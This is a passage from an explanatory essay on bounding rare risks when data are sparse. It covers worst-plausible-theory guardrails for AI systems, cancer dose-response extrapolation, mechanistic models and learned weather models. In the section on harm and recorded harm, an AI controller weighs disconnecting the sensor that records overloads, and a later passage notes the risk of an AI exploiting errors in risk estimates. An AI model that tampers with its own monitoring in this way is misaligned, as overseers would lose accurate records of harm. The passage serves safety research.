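A theory here is a complete probability distribution over everything the system will observe, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. With theories ranked by posterior weight, largest first, a theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is 1 in 2,000 and five theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 9.9%, 0.09% and 0.01%, the first four are plausible and the fifth is not.

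Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior weight, and δ the chance of failure that the engineers will accept. If α is less than δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, τ*, data) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ, data),

where the maximum is over the plausible theories τ. The inequality holds at all times and for every action and situation x. If the true theory starts with 5% of the weight and the engineers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 1 in 2,000.

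The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to leave the set. Let w be its posterior weight. By Bayes' rule, an observation z multiplies w by p*(z)/p̄(z), where p* is the true theory's probability for z and p̄ is the weighted average over all theories. It therefore multiplies 1/w by p̄(z)/p*(z). Since z occurs with probability p*(z), the expected multiplier is

Σ p*(z) · p̄(z)/p*(z) = Σ p̄(z) ≤ 1,

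so 1/w never grows on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that such a quantity has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1-in-20 chance of growing twentyfold, people could profit by buying the share and waiting. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, w never falls below δ · P(τ*), which is more than α, and the true theory stays in the set.

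This argument doesn't require independent observations, so the data can depend on the system's own past actions. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler version uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. That theory's prediction eventually becomes a valid bound, but the theorem doesn't establish how many observations this takes.

The rule works well for the two barrier tails that no check could separate. Suppose an engineer gives the heavier tail a prior weight of 1%, and none of the 1,000 loads passes the threshold. The averaged risk per trial is about 3 in 10 million, but under the worst plausible theory it is 2.8 in 100,000, about 86 times as high. A colleague who started with even odds gets the same bound, because the prior affects only whether the heavier tail counts as plausible.

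### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown average rewards. Their bandit had ten arms, and each arm had or lacked each of ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that were also on a hidden list, and each reward included random noise. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and learned from the rewards. It favoured arms with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode. Otherwise, an episode ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm.

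The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. One guardrail used the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know. It almost eliminated deaths when it allowed only very small risks, but not when it allowed risks of up to 10% per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A second guardrail used the probability averaged over theories, and it also prevented deaths when the limit was strict.

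The worst-plausible-theory guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the set of plausible theories was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths and reward were both low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average.

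At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A 95% guarantee needs α below about 1 in 20,000 here, because each list has a prior weight of only 1 in 1,024.

### If the true theory is missing

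The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's main assumption, that the true theory has some prior weight. Almost any world model that includes people or weather violates this assumption, since such problems are M-open.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the candidates nearest to it in KL divergence can replace it in their result about where the posterior settles. But with the same substitution, the harm bound guarantees only that the worst plausible theory predicts at least as much harm as the nearest candidate does, and that candidate may predict much less than the true harm. A model within 0.01 nats of the truth can still understate a small probability more than a thousandfold.

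The theory that predicts harm more accurately can also drop out of the set of plausible theories. In the earlier example of collapsing weights, model A described ordinary loads better by 0.05 nats per observation, but model B described the tail correctly. With even priors and α at 1 in 2,000, B typically drops out after about 150 observations. The bound is then A's probability of a destructive load, 4.5 in 100 million, although the true probability is 2.8 in 100,000.

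An even simpler example, adapted from the paper's appendix, uses a fair coin and counts heads as harm. The two candidate theories put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, so they are equally near the truth, and the posterior swings between them forever. With even priors and the same α, the 60% theory drops out whenever tails lead heads by 19 or more, which leaves a bound of 40% on a risk of 50%. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that tails lead by at least that much is about 27%. If either theory were true, the chance of the bound ever failing would be at most about 0.1%.

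A guardrail also affects which theory counts as nearest to the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses learners whose candidate theories are all wrong, and describes them as favouring the theories nearest to the truth on the data their own behaviour generates. If a guardrail never allows fast gate closings, the data won't include their effects, and the favoured theory can be badly wrong about them.

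One way to give the true theory some weight is to include every theory that a computer program can express. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a class contains a correct model, under a prior that gives exponentially less weight to longer descriptions. But if each extra bit halves the weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write, or about 125 characters, starts with a weight of around 10^−301. The 2024 theorem would then need an even smaller α.

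A set that large would include some absurd theories. One might match the best theory on every past observation but predict that the next gate movement will destroy the barrier. If adding that prediction takes 50 characters, it reduces the theory's weight by a factor of about 10^120, which is not nearly enough to exclude it. Similar theories would exist for every other action, so the guardrail would reject everything. The 2024 paper lists overcaution as its first open problem and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Other open problems include finding the worst plausible theory quickly enough to check each action and preventing the AI system from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

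### Harm and recorded harm

Two theories can make identical predictions about all the data and still disagree about which actions are harmful. Suppose a sensor records overloads of the barrier. One theory defines harm as an overload, and the other defines it as a recorded overload. Bengio and colleagues point out that the odds between two such theories do not change while the recording works, however long the record gets.

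Suppose an AI controller considers disconnecting the sensor, which would let it run the gates in a way that causes an overload in 10% of years. The first theory puts the yearly probability of harm at 10%, and the second puts it at zero. If the first theory has a weight of 1%, the average probability is 1 in 1,000, which is within the 1-in-500 limit. The worst plausible theory gives 10%, so the guardrail rejects the plan.

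This is a good reason to keep both theories in the set, since no quantity of accurate records could raise the 1%. But the protection may not last beyond a first failure. Once the sensor stops working, its readings follow the second theory and count as evidence against the first, which may quickly lose weight and drop out of the set. The guardrail therefore has to prevent the first act of tampering, which it can do if tampering also counts as harmful under the first theory and that theory started with enough prior weight.

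### LawZero's later argument

The 2026 paper, from the research organisation LawZero, returns to averaging over theories instead of using the worst plausible one. It describes an AI system called a predictor, trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Because these estimates are averages, any extra caution has to come from lowering the threshold.

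The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause harm. Its upper bound on the probability of this is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training scores, and the second is a limit on how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

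The theorem also measures danger by the posterior probability of harm, not the true probability. If the posterior gives too little weight to a heavy tail, a predictor that reproduces this mistake counts as accurate. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. LawZero's summary says the argument doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

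Another assumption is that every mechanism behind future events has already operated in the past. That is reasonable for the laws of physics. For example, the same hydraulics apply to an overflowing reservoir as to a half-full one. But a record without overflows may not show which of several candidate mechanisms is correct. The paper warns that a predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, and compares this to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested regimes.

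Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. According to the paper, developers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

### Sets of probabilities

A set of plausible theories still depends on a prior, because the weights determine which theories are in it. Another approach assigns no weights where there is no basis for them. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. A decision-maker with such a set judges each action by its worst expected result under any of those distributions.

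*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms. The first gives a reward with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. An unknown, possibly hostile process sets the probabilities anew at every step. A cautious agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has given more rewards so far, because past results don't help predict the next step.

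In a second experiment, the arms gave rewards with probabilities of 30% and 70%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm could also deduct 1,000 points. The cautious agent took safe and risky worlds equally seriously without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to the world being risky.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret (expected reward lost) |
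|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cautious | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Cautious | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the damage that a badly wrong prior would have caused, but it led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The cautious agent's set included the risky world from the start, so the experiment tested a wrong prior but, like the exploding-bandit experiment, didn't test a missing theory.

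Sets of probabilities can help with missing theories, because a hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies models in which a hypothesis places a single inequality on an expected value if the learner takes a recommended action, and allows any outcome if it takes any other. The engineers could similarly state a limit on the average load without describing the weather that produces it. Such a hypothesis can be true even if nobody can write down the full process. However, the learner's guarantee is weaker, because it compares the learner's results only with the worst case that the true hypothesis allows.

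Distributionally robust methods build the set around a single model by including every distribution within a chosen distance of it. With a limit of 0.01 nats in KL divergence, a model that puts the probability of harm at 1 in a million gives the worst case calculated earlier, about 1.6 in 1,000. Lowering the model's probability a thousandfold, to 1 in a billion, only halves the worst case, to about 0.8 in 1,000. The choice of distance therefore matters far more than the model's prediction, and held-out data can't determine which distance to use.

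### Sound overapproximation

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues define a related idea, the sound abstraction, using a detailed and a simplified description of a system. Roughly, whatever can happen next in the detailed description must correspond to something the simplified one allows. If a safety property holds for everything the simplified model allows, it holds for the real system too.

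Suppose the flood barrier fails above 120 tonnes, and the load has two parts. The river contributes between 60 and 90 tonnes, and the engineers make no claim about which values are more likely. The worst waves of the year add an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 tonnes, regardless of the river's load. If the river contributes 60 tonnes, the barrier fails only if the waves add more than 60, which has a probability of e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million. If the river contributes 90, the waves need to add only more than 30, which has a probability of e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 1,800. The verifier uses the higher probability, which is within the barrier's limit of 1 in 500.

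This proof holds for any pattern of river levels within the range, including one that an adversary chose. But if an overflowing reservoir can push the river's contribution to 100 tonnes, the probability is e^(−5), or about 1 in 150, and the barrier fails. A record with no overflow fits either range.

A model that leaves out something real can still give a valid bound if it is pessimistic enough elsewhere, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out for systems that learn while staying safe. If the waves have a mean of 2.5 tonnes, the true risk with the river at 100 is about 1 in 3,000, so the figure of 1 in 1,800 is still high enough. Similarly, a guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory doesn't need the true theory in its set, as long as, for each action it considers, some theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as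 the true one. This condition is much easier to meet than having the true theory in the set, but engineers can't confirm it from the record either.

It remains an open question whether anyone can build sound models that are also useful. A model that allows anything to happen is always sound, but in its worst case disaster is certain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, has dismissed the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches a partly unknown reality. One example in the talk is a proposal to require proof that synthesised DNA is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says meeting that requirement would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

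Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Ammann argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. Because this test is conservative, it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The suggestion shows how to avoid simulating a whole body, but it covers only one route to harm. A bacterium that produces a toxin can make people ill without entering their cells.

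The two agree more about open domains than their argument suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one. That works if the system is safe whatever people do. Otherwise the engineers have to exclude some behaviours, and they need evidence about people to justify that.

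A sound guardrail, one that blocks every forbidden output, may also have to block permitted ones, even when the forbidden outputs are precisely defined. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that it must block infinitely many permitted texts if the language model can produce any finite text and no algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would affect ordinary users, and the paper warns that blocking permitted outputs can create other risks.

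The barrier is a much easier case. Its engineers can't learn the river's upper limit from a record without overflows, but they can calculate how much water the reservoir would release and how much of it the channel could carry.

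## When knowledge of mechanism justifies extrapolation

The engineers at the flood barrier have no record of an overflowing reservoir, but they know a lot about how water behaves. They could use that knowledge to build a mechanistic model, whose parts represent real components and causes that people can study separately. A phenomenological model only reproduces observed inputs and outputs. The logistic curve for the shuttle's O-rings was phenomenological, because it turned a temperature into a probability of damage and no part of it represented rubber or gas. The two kinds of model can fit the same data equally well. Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have had to choose between such models for decades, because people are exposed to doses far below any that a laboratory can usefully test.

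### Three curves for one chemical

In a typical experiment, researchers give 50 animals a high dose for most of their lives and count the tumours. If fewer than about five animals develop tumours, the researchers can seldom tell whether the dose caused them or they would have appeared anyway. They therefore have to extrapolate from high doses to estimate the risk at the doses people receive.

*Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1981) compared three curves for extrapolating cancer risk to low doses. The one-hit curve assumes that a single interaction between the chemical and a cell's DNA can start a tumour, so the risk at dose d is 1 − e^(−λd). The log-normal and log-logistic curves assume that each animal has its own tolerance, and describe how tolerances vary without explaining how tumours arise. All three curves give tumours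 in half of the animals at a dose of 1.

| Dose | Log-normal, cases per million animals | Log-logistic, cases per million animals | One-hit, cases per million animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1/16 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1/100 | 500 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.5 | 260 | 700 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.001 | 16 | 70 |

At a sixteenth of the dose, the log-normal curve predicts one tumour in a group of 50 animals and the other curves predict two. No experiment of practical size could tell them apart. At the lowest dose, the one-hit risk is 70,000 times the log-normal risk. The true gap is probably wider, since extending the log-normal curve from its values at high doses gives a risk there about 65 times smaller than the published one.

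Regulators sometimes call a dose "virtually safe" if it causes one cancer in a million lifetimes. Going by the figures in the table, that dose is about 1/700,000 under the one-hit curve, 1/100,000 under the log-logistic curve and 1/1,500 under the log-normal curve. A regulator who trusted the log-normal curve would permit nearly 500 times as much exposure as one who trusted the one-hit curve.

### An argument from mechanism

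Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) proposed a way to determine the shape of the dose-response curve without low-dose data. People develop cancer even without exposure to the chemical. If the chemical adds to a process already causing these cancers, the response is linear at low doses under almost any model.

Suppose the risk is proportional to the square of the total dose, and existing causes are equivalent to a dose of 1. Adding a dose d raises the risk in proportion to

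(1 + d)² − 1² = 2d + d².

For small d the squared term hardly matters, so halving the added dose halves the added risk. Without existing causes, the added risk would be d², and halving the dose would cut it to a quarter. Crump and colleagues also show that linear extrapolation is quite accurate wherever the added risk is smaller than the spontaneous risk. In this example, the two are equal at d = 0.41, and a straight line from that point to zero overstates the added risk at very low doses by about 21%.

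The argument infers the curve's shape from whether the chemical joins an existing biological process. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, reviews several very large animal experiments that bear on it. In one, Peto and colleagues gave more than 4,000 rats two related carcinogens at up to 16 dose levels. Some untreated rats developed liver tumours, and below one part per million the extra liver tumours were roughly proportional to dose. Oesophageal tumours, which no untreated rat developed, were not proportional to dose. Additivity predicts this pattern, but the evidence at the lowest doses is thin. The trend in liver tumours across the four lowest levels was barely significant, even with both chemicals and both sexes pooled.

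Other experiments gave dose-response curves of different shapes. Researchers fed a carcinogen from another family to 40,800 trout and tried nine models, of which three fitted. The usual linear extrapolation was 500 to 1,500 times more conservative than those three. But only about 0.1% of trout develop liver tumours spontaneously, according to *Indoles Derived From Glucobrassicin*, so the additivity argument justifies expecting linear extrapolation to be accurate only for added risks below about 0.1%. The experiment measured risks down to 1 cancer in 5,000 fish, only a little below that level. For aflatoxin, a poison from mould, *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* reports a linear response in trout.

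Linear extrapolation can also underestimate risk. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) painted mice with a carcinogen and then with a substance that promotes tumours. Cutting the carcinogen dose 30-fold cut the effect only 3-fold, because even the lowest dose had nearly saturated the response. A straight line drawn from the high doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

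Using more animals doesn't necessarily settle the argument. The largest mouse experiment used 24,192 mice. Its investigators reported a nearly linear response, but a committee of the Society of Toxicology reanalysed the data and concluded that the chemical had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 parts per million. Two other researchers calculated that confirming the small change seen at the lowest dose would have taken 27,000 mice at that dose alone.

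### How regulators choose

American regulators have mostly used a curve that is linear at low doses. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced a straight line with Crump's model, which behaves like a straight line at low doses. According to OTA, the agency's assessment group said there was "no really solid scientific basis" for any such model. British agencies preferred to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They have since considered the margin of exposure, which is the ratio of a dose with a measurable effect in animals to the dose people receive. A ratio above 10,000 counts as a low concern.

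Most participants in a later workshop, described in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, favoured linear extrapolation unless there was enough evidence about how a chemical causes disease to justify another model. They noted that linear extrapolation is compatible with every person having a threshold, because thresholds vary and other exposures have already brought some people close to theirs. Radiation limits are also based on linear extrapolation, with 10 millisieverts assumed to carry a hundredth of the excess cancer risk of 1,000, although *Reanalysis of cancer mortality in Japanese A-bomb survivors* objects that nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear at such low doses.

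This is a reasonable policy for deciding under ignorance. It gives manufacturers a reason to investigate mechanisms, because good evidence can replace the default. But it is cautious only if the true curve lies below the line, which was not the case for the mouse skin.

### What a mechanism adds

A mechanistic model for the barrier could start from the conservation of water, which means that the change in the water stored in the reservoir equals the inflow minus the outflow. Suppose the reservoir has never released more than 100 cubic metres per second, but a gauge upstream once measured 400 flowing in for a whole day. The reservoir had room for that water, but if it had been full, nearly 400 cubic metres per second would soon have flowed down the river. The engineers can conclude this even though the record at the barrier contains no flow above 100. A curve fitted to that record would give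 them no reason to expect 400.

Engineers can also measure parts of the model separately. The flow over a simple spillway is roughly proportional to its width and to the water's depth raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the depth multiplies the flow by about 2.8. A laboratory can measure the constant of proportionality on a scale model without waiting for a flood. The relationship remains useful if the engineers widen the spillway or build one on another river. In contrast, the coefficients in a regression of barrier load on rainfall combine the effects of the reservoir, channel and gates, so they could become wrong if any of these changes.

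A mechanistic model can also come with conditions that someone can check. The spillway formula holds only if debris doesn't block the opening and the dam stays standing. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to proofs about AI systems. They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide, with a trained black-box simulator near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited higher up, and formally verified abstractions of physical laws higher still. For the last type, they suggest that the specification also forbid the system from leaving the domain where the physical theories are known to be accurate. They accept that such models would require an immense amount of computation. They also propose combining approximate models of different parts, much as fault trees combine failures.

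### Which mechanisms must stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study a precise version of this problem, called transportability. Researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the effect of the same action in another, where they can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to represent what the populations share, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ. Their method then determines whether the result carries over and, if so, which measurements to combine.

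Suppose engineers close the barrier's gates early in randomly chosen storms. The load then passes 80 tonnes in 2% of storms with open water and 10% of storms with ice. One storm in ten has ice, so the overall figure is 2.8%. At a second site half the storms have ice. If that is the only difference, the figure there is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

Here y is a load above 80 tonnes, z is the state of the water, and the star marks the second site. do(x) means intervening to close the gates early, rather than observing storms in which they closed early. The formula holds only if the gates, the ice and the barrier produce loads in the same way at both sites. If the second barrier has a different type of gate, a marker also points at the load, and the engineers need a new experiment.

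The right correction depends on why the populations differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives one example in which two populations have different ages and another in which they have the same ages but a measured variable reflects age differently. Reweighting by the measured variable can be right in the first case. In the second, the experimental result carries over unchanged, so reweighting would introduce an error. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the variable measures, not just that its average differs between the populations.

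Extrapolation from animals to people raises this question too. Some chemicals may cause cancer in laboratory animals by first producing stones in the body. If the doses people receive produce no stones, the animal result seems irrelevant to people. According to OTA, this reasoning could fail if some people form stones at much lower doses than animals do, or if the chemical causes cancer in people by another route.

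Like reweighting, a selection diagram can't fill gaps in the data. If the first site had never had ice, the engineers would need physics or an experiment with ice.

### A transformer trained on orbits

A flexible model might discover the mechanism by itself, given enough data. Planetary motion is a natural test of this, because Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. Kepler's description is enough to predict a planet's future path along the same orbit, but Newton's law also applies to a spacecraft that fires its engine or a planet that passes a second star.

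Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. The training data covered 10 million systems of up to ten planets each, or about 20 billion tokens. On new systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets would not move.

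The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, but the predicted forces were poor. In a larger version with thousands of systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and three did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

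That comparison favours the simple method, because the transformer had to infer the masses, and a small planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting formula still had the force falling exponentially with distance. The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the inaccurate force predictions, since a formula search will return some formula for any set of bad predictions. The researchers also gave a short version of the task to three commercial language models from 2025, without telling them that the numbers were forces. The results were similarly poor for most systems.

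In the follow-up *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original experiment represented space. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model predicted orbits better than the best version with bins.

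What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. There is a simple reason for this. If a is the acceleration and Δt the time between positions, the next position is approximately

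2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)².

A model that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so to predict well it has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, so the original result did not reflect a general limit. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires only two. The model with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose between the two models by their scores on held-out orbits would have discarded the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

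### How mechanistic models fail

A mechanistic model can leave out a cause, as the designers of the radar at Thule left out the moon. The standard models of infection risk used in food and water safety leave out cooperation among bacteria. They assume that each bacterium has its own independent chance of causing disease, which gives a curve much like the one-hit curve for cancer. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* tested this assumption in two experiments on 2,073 insect larvae. The researchers fitted the two most common models to the doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae and chose the better fit, as a risk assessor would. At lower doses, the chosen model overestimated the risk. These bacteria help one another, so a few of them are less dangerous than their share of a large dose would suggest. The error was on the safe side, but the good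 fit at high doses had not revealed it.

Data may also fail to determine a model's parameters, even if the mechanism is right. The multistage model of cancer assumes that a cell passes through several stages before it becomes malignant. Without spontaneous tumours, a two-stage version is

P(d) = 1 − exp[−(λ₁d + λ₂d²)].

Suppose one analyst estimates λ₁ as 0.2 and λ₂ as 0.493, while another estimates 0 and 0.693. Both models predict tumours in half of the animals at a dose of 1. At half that dose, they predict tumours in 10 and 8 of 50 animals, a difference that chance could easily hide. At a thousandth of the dose, the risk is 1 in 5,000 in the first model and 1 in 1.4 million in the second. These risks differ by a factor of nearly 300, even though the analysts agree about the biology.

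Many useful laws are approximations with a limited range. At low concentrations, the body often removes a chemical at a rate proportional to its concentration, but the enzymes that remove it have a maximum rate. The usual formula for the rate is Vc/(K + c), where c is the concentration, V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration at which the rate is V/2. At low concentrations this is close to Vc/K, but at nine times K that approximation overstates the rate tenfold. High doses in animal tests may therefore cause harm that small doses would not.

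People may also trust a model too readily because it looks like biology or physics. The multistage model has parameters with biological names, but analysts usually choose their values by fitting tumour counts at two or three doses, as they would for any flexible curve. Results published by the National Academies suggest that the biology contributes little in practice. Across many chemicals, the model's upper bound on risk at low doses had a correlation of 0.94 with the highest dose the animals could tolerate, after taking logarithms. A method that used no model of cancer had a correlation of 0.96, so both methods were mostly converting one measure of toxicity into another.

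### The case for judging by prediction alone

Many researchers think accurate prediction is the only test a model needs to pass. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that his colleagues too readily trusted simple models of how data arise and should judge models by their accuracy on new cases. Later results support much of this view. Learned models predict protein structures far better than earlier physics simulations did, and they now compete with physics-based weather forecasts. Mechanistic models have often failed because experts were wrong about the mechanism. Scientists confirmed even Newton's law only by checking its predictions.

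That point is right, but Newton's law successfully predicted tides, pendulums and comets as well as planets. A model that predicts only a planet's next position has passed a much narrower test. In a small demonstration, Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two of them, a recurrent network and a newer design called Mamba-2, chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. They then trained both networks further to judge which player had more pieces on the board. The recurrent network was right 79% of the time and Mamba-2 97%, a difference that was little evident in their scores on legal moves.

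The dispute is therefore mostly about which predictions matter. For a task with plenty of new cases from the same conditions, held-out accuracy is the right test, and a learned model that is more accurate is the better choice. Engineers who need to know what happens when the reservoir overflows have no such cases, so they can only test the parts of a model, or its predictions about other situations where the same mechanism operates.

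### Evidence that doesn't come from fit

The best evidence for a mechanism comes from measurements that were not used to fit the model. If a laboratory measures the spillway's constant and the engineers then predict the flow in a moderate spill at another dam with the same design, they have no parameter left to adjust. A correct prediction supports both the formula and the constant. A regression with three free coefficients could match the same flow even if it described the spillway wrongly.

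Deliberately changing one part of a system is especially informative. Engineers could have cooled an O-ring to 31°F on a test bench and measured how quickly it sealed, to test the proposed cause of failure under launch conditions. A mechanism also gains support when it predicts a difference that rival mechanisms don't, as additivity did for the liver and oesophagus in the rats. If it is safe, tests should continue until the model fails, because engineers need to know its range of validity.

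For the barrier, such evidence could make the existing record sufficient to show that the risk is within the limit. Of the two models of an overflow, one predicted that it would overload the barrier 1% of the time and the other that it always would. Suppose that hydraulic calculations, tests on a scale model and strength tests on the steel show that the figure is at most 3%. Fifty years without an overflow support an upper bound of about 6% on its yearly probability. Leaving aside other causes, the yearly risk of an overload is then at most 0.03 × 0.06, or about 1 in 560, which just meets the limit of 1 in 500. The engineers would still be assuming that the next 50 years of rain will resemble the last 50.

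## A test case in learned weather models and record-breaking events

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past weather. These models now often score better on average than the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades, and they run at least 10,000 times faster. They offer a direct test of whether good average scores carry over to events outside the data, because forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that follows, and new records are common.

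Physics-based models are largely mechanistic because they solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models are phenomenological. Most are trained on ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather also used to train the AI climate models described earlier, and advance the state of the atmosphere a few hours at a time.

The accuracy of learned weather models doesn't show that they work the way the atmosphere does. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to forecast the weather and another to run it backwards. The forecasts were useful up to 9.1 days ahead, and the backward predictions up to 6.5 days into the past. A model that uses the equations of physics fails quickly when run backwards, because reversing friction and mixing makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The researchers attribute the networks' success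 to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. They also compared versions of a learned model called Pangu-Weather with 24-hour and one-hour time steps. Small disturbances grew more like they do in physics-based models when the steps were one hour, but the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

### Training without the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests a learned model, FourCastNet, on simulated "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record. Researchers usually have to wait for such events, but this team simulated them by deleting data. They removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly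 all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data in total. For a control set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 later storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from networks trained with strong storms went below 970 hPa, while every forecast from networks trained without them stayed above 980 hPa. When the networks trained without strong storms started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Forecasters relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

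The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as those trained with them on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the strongest storms about as well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds.

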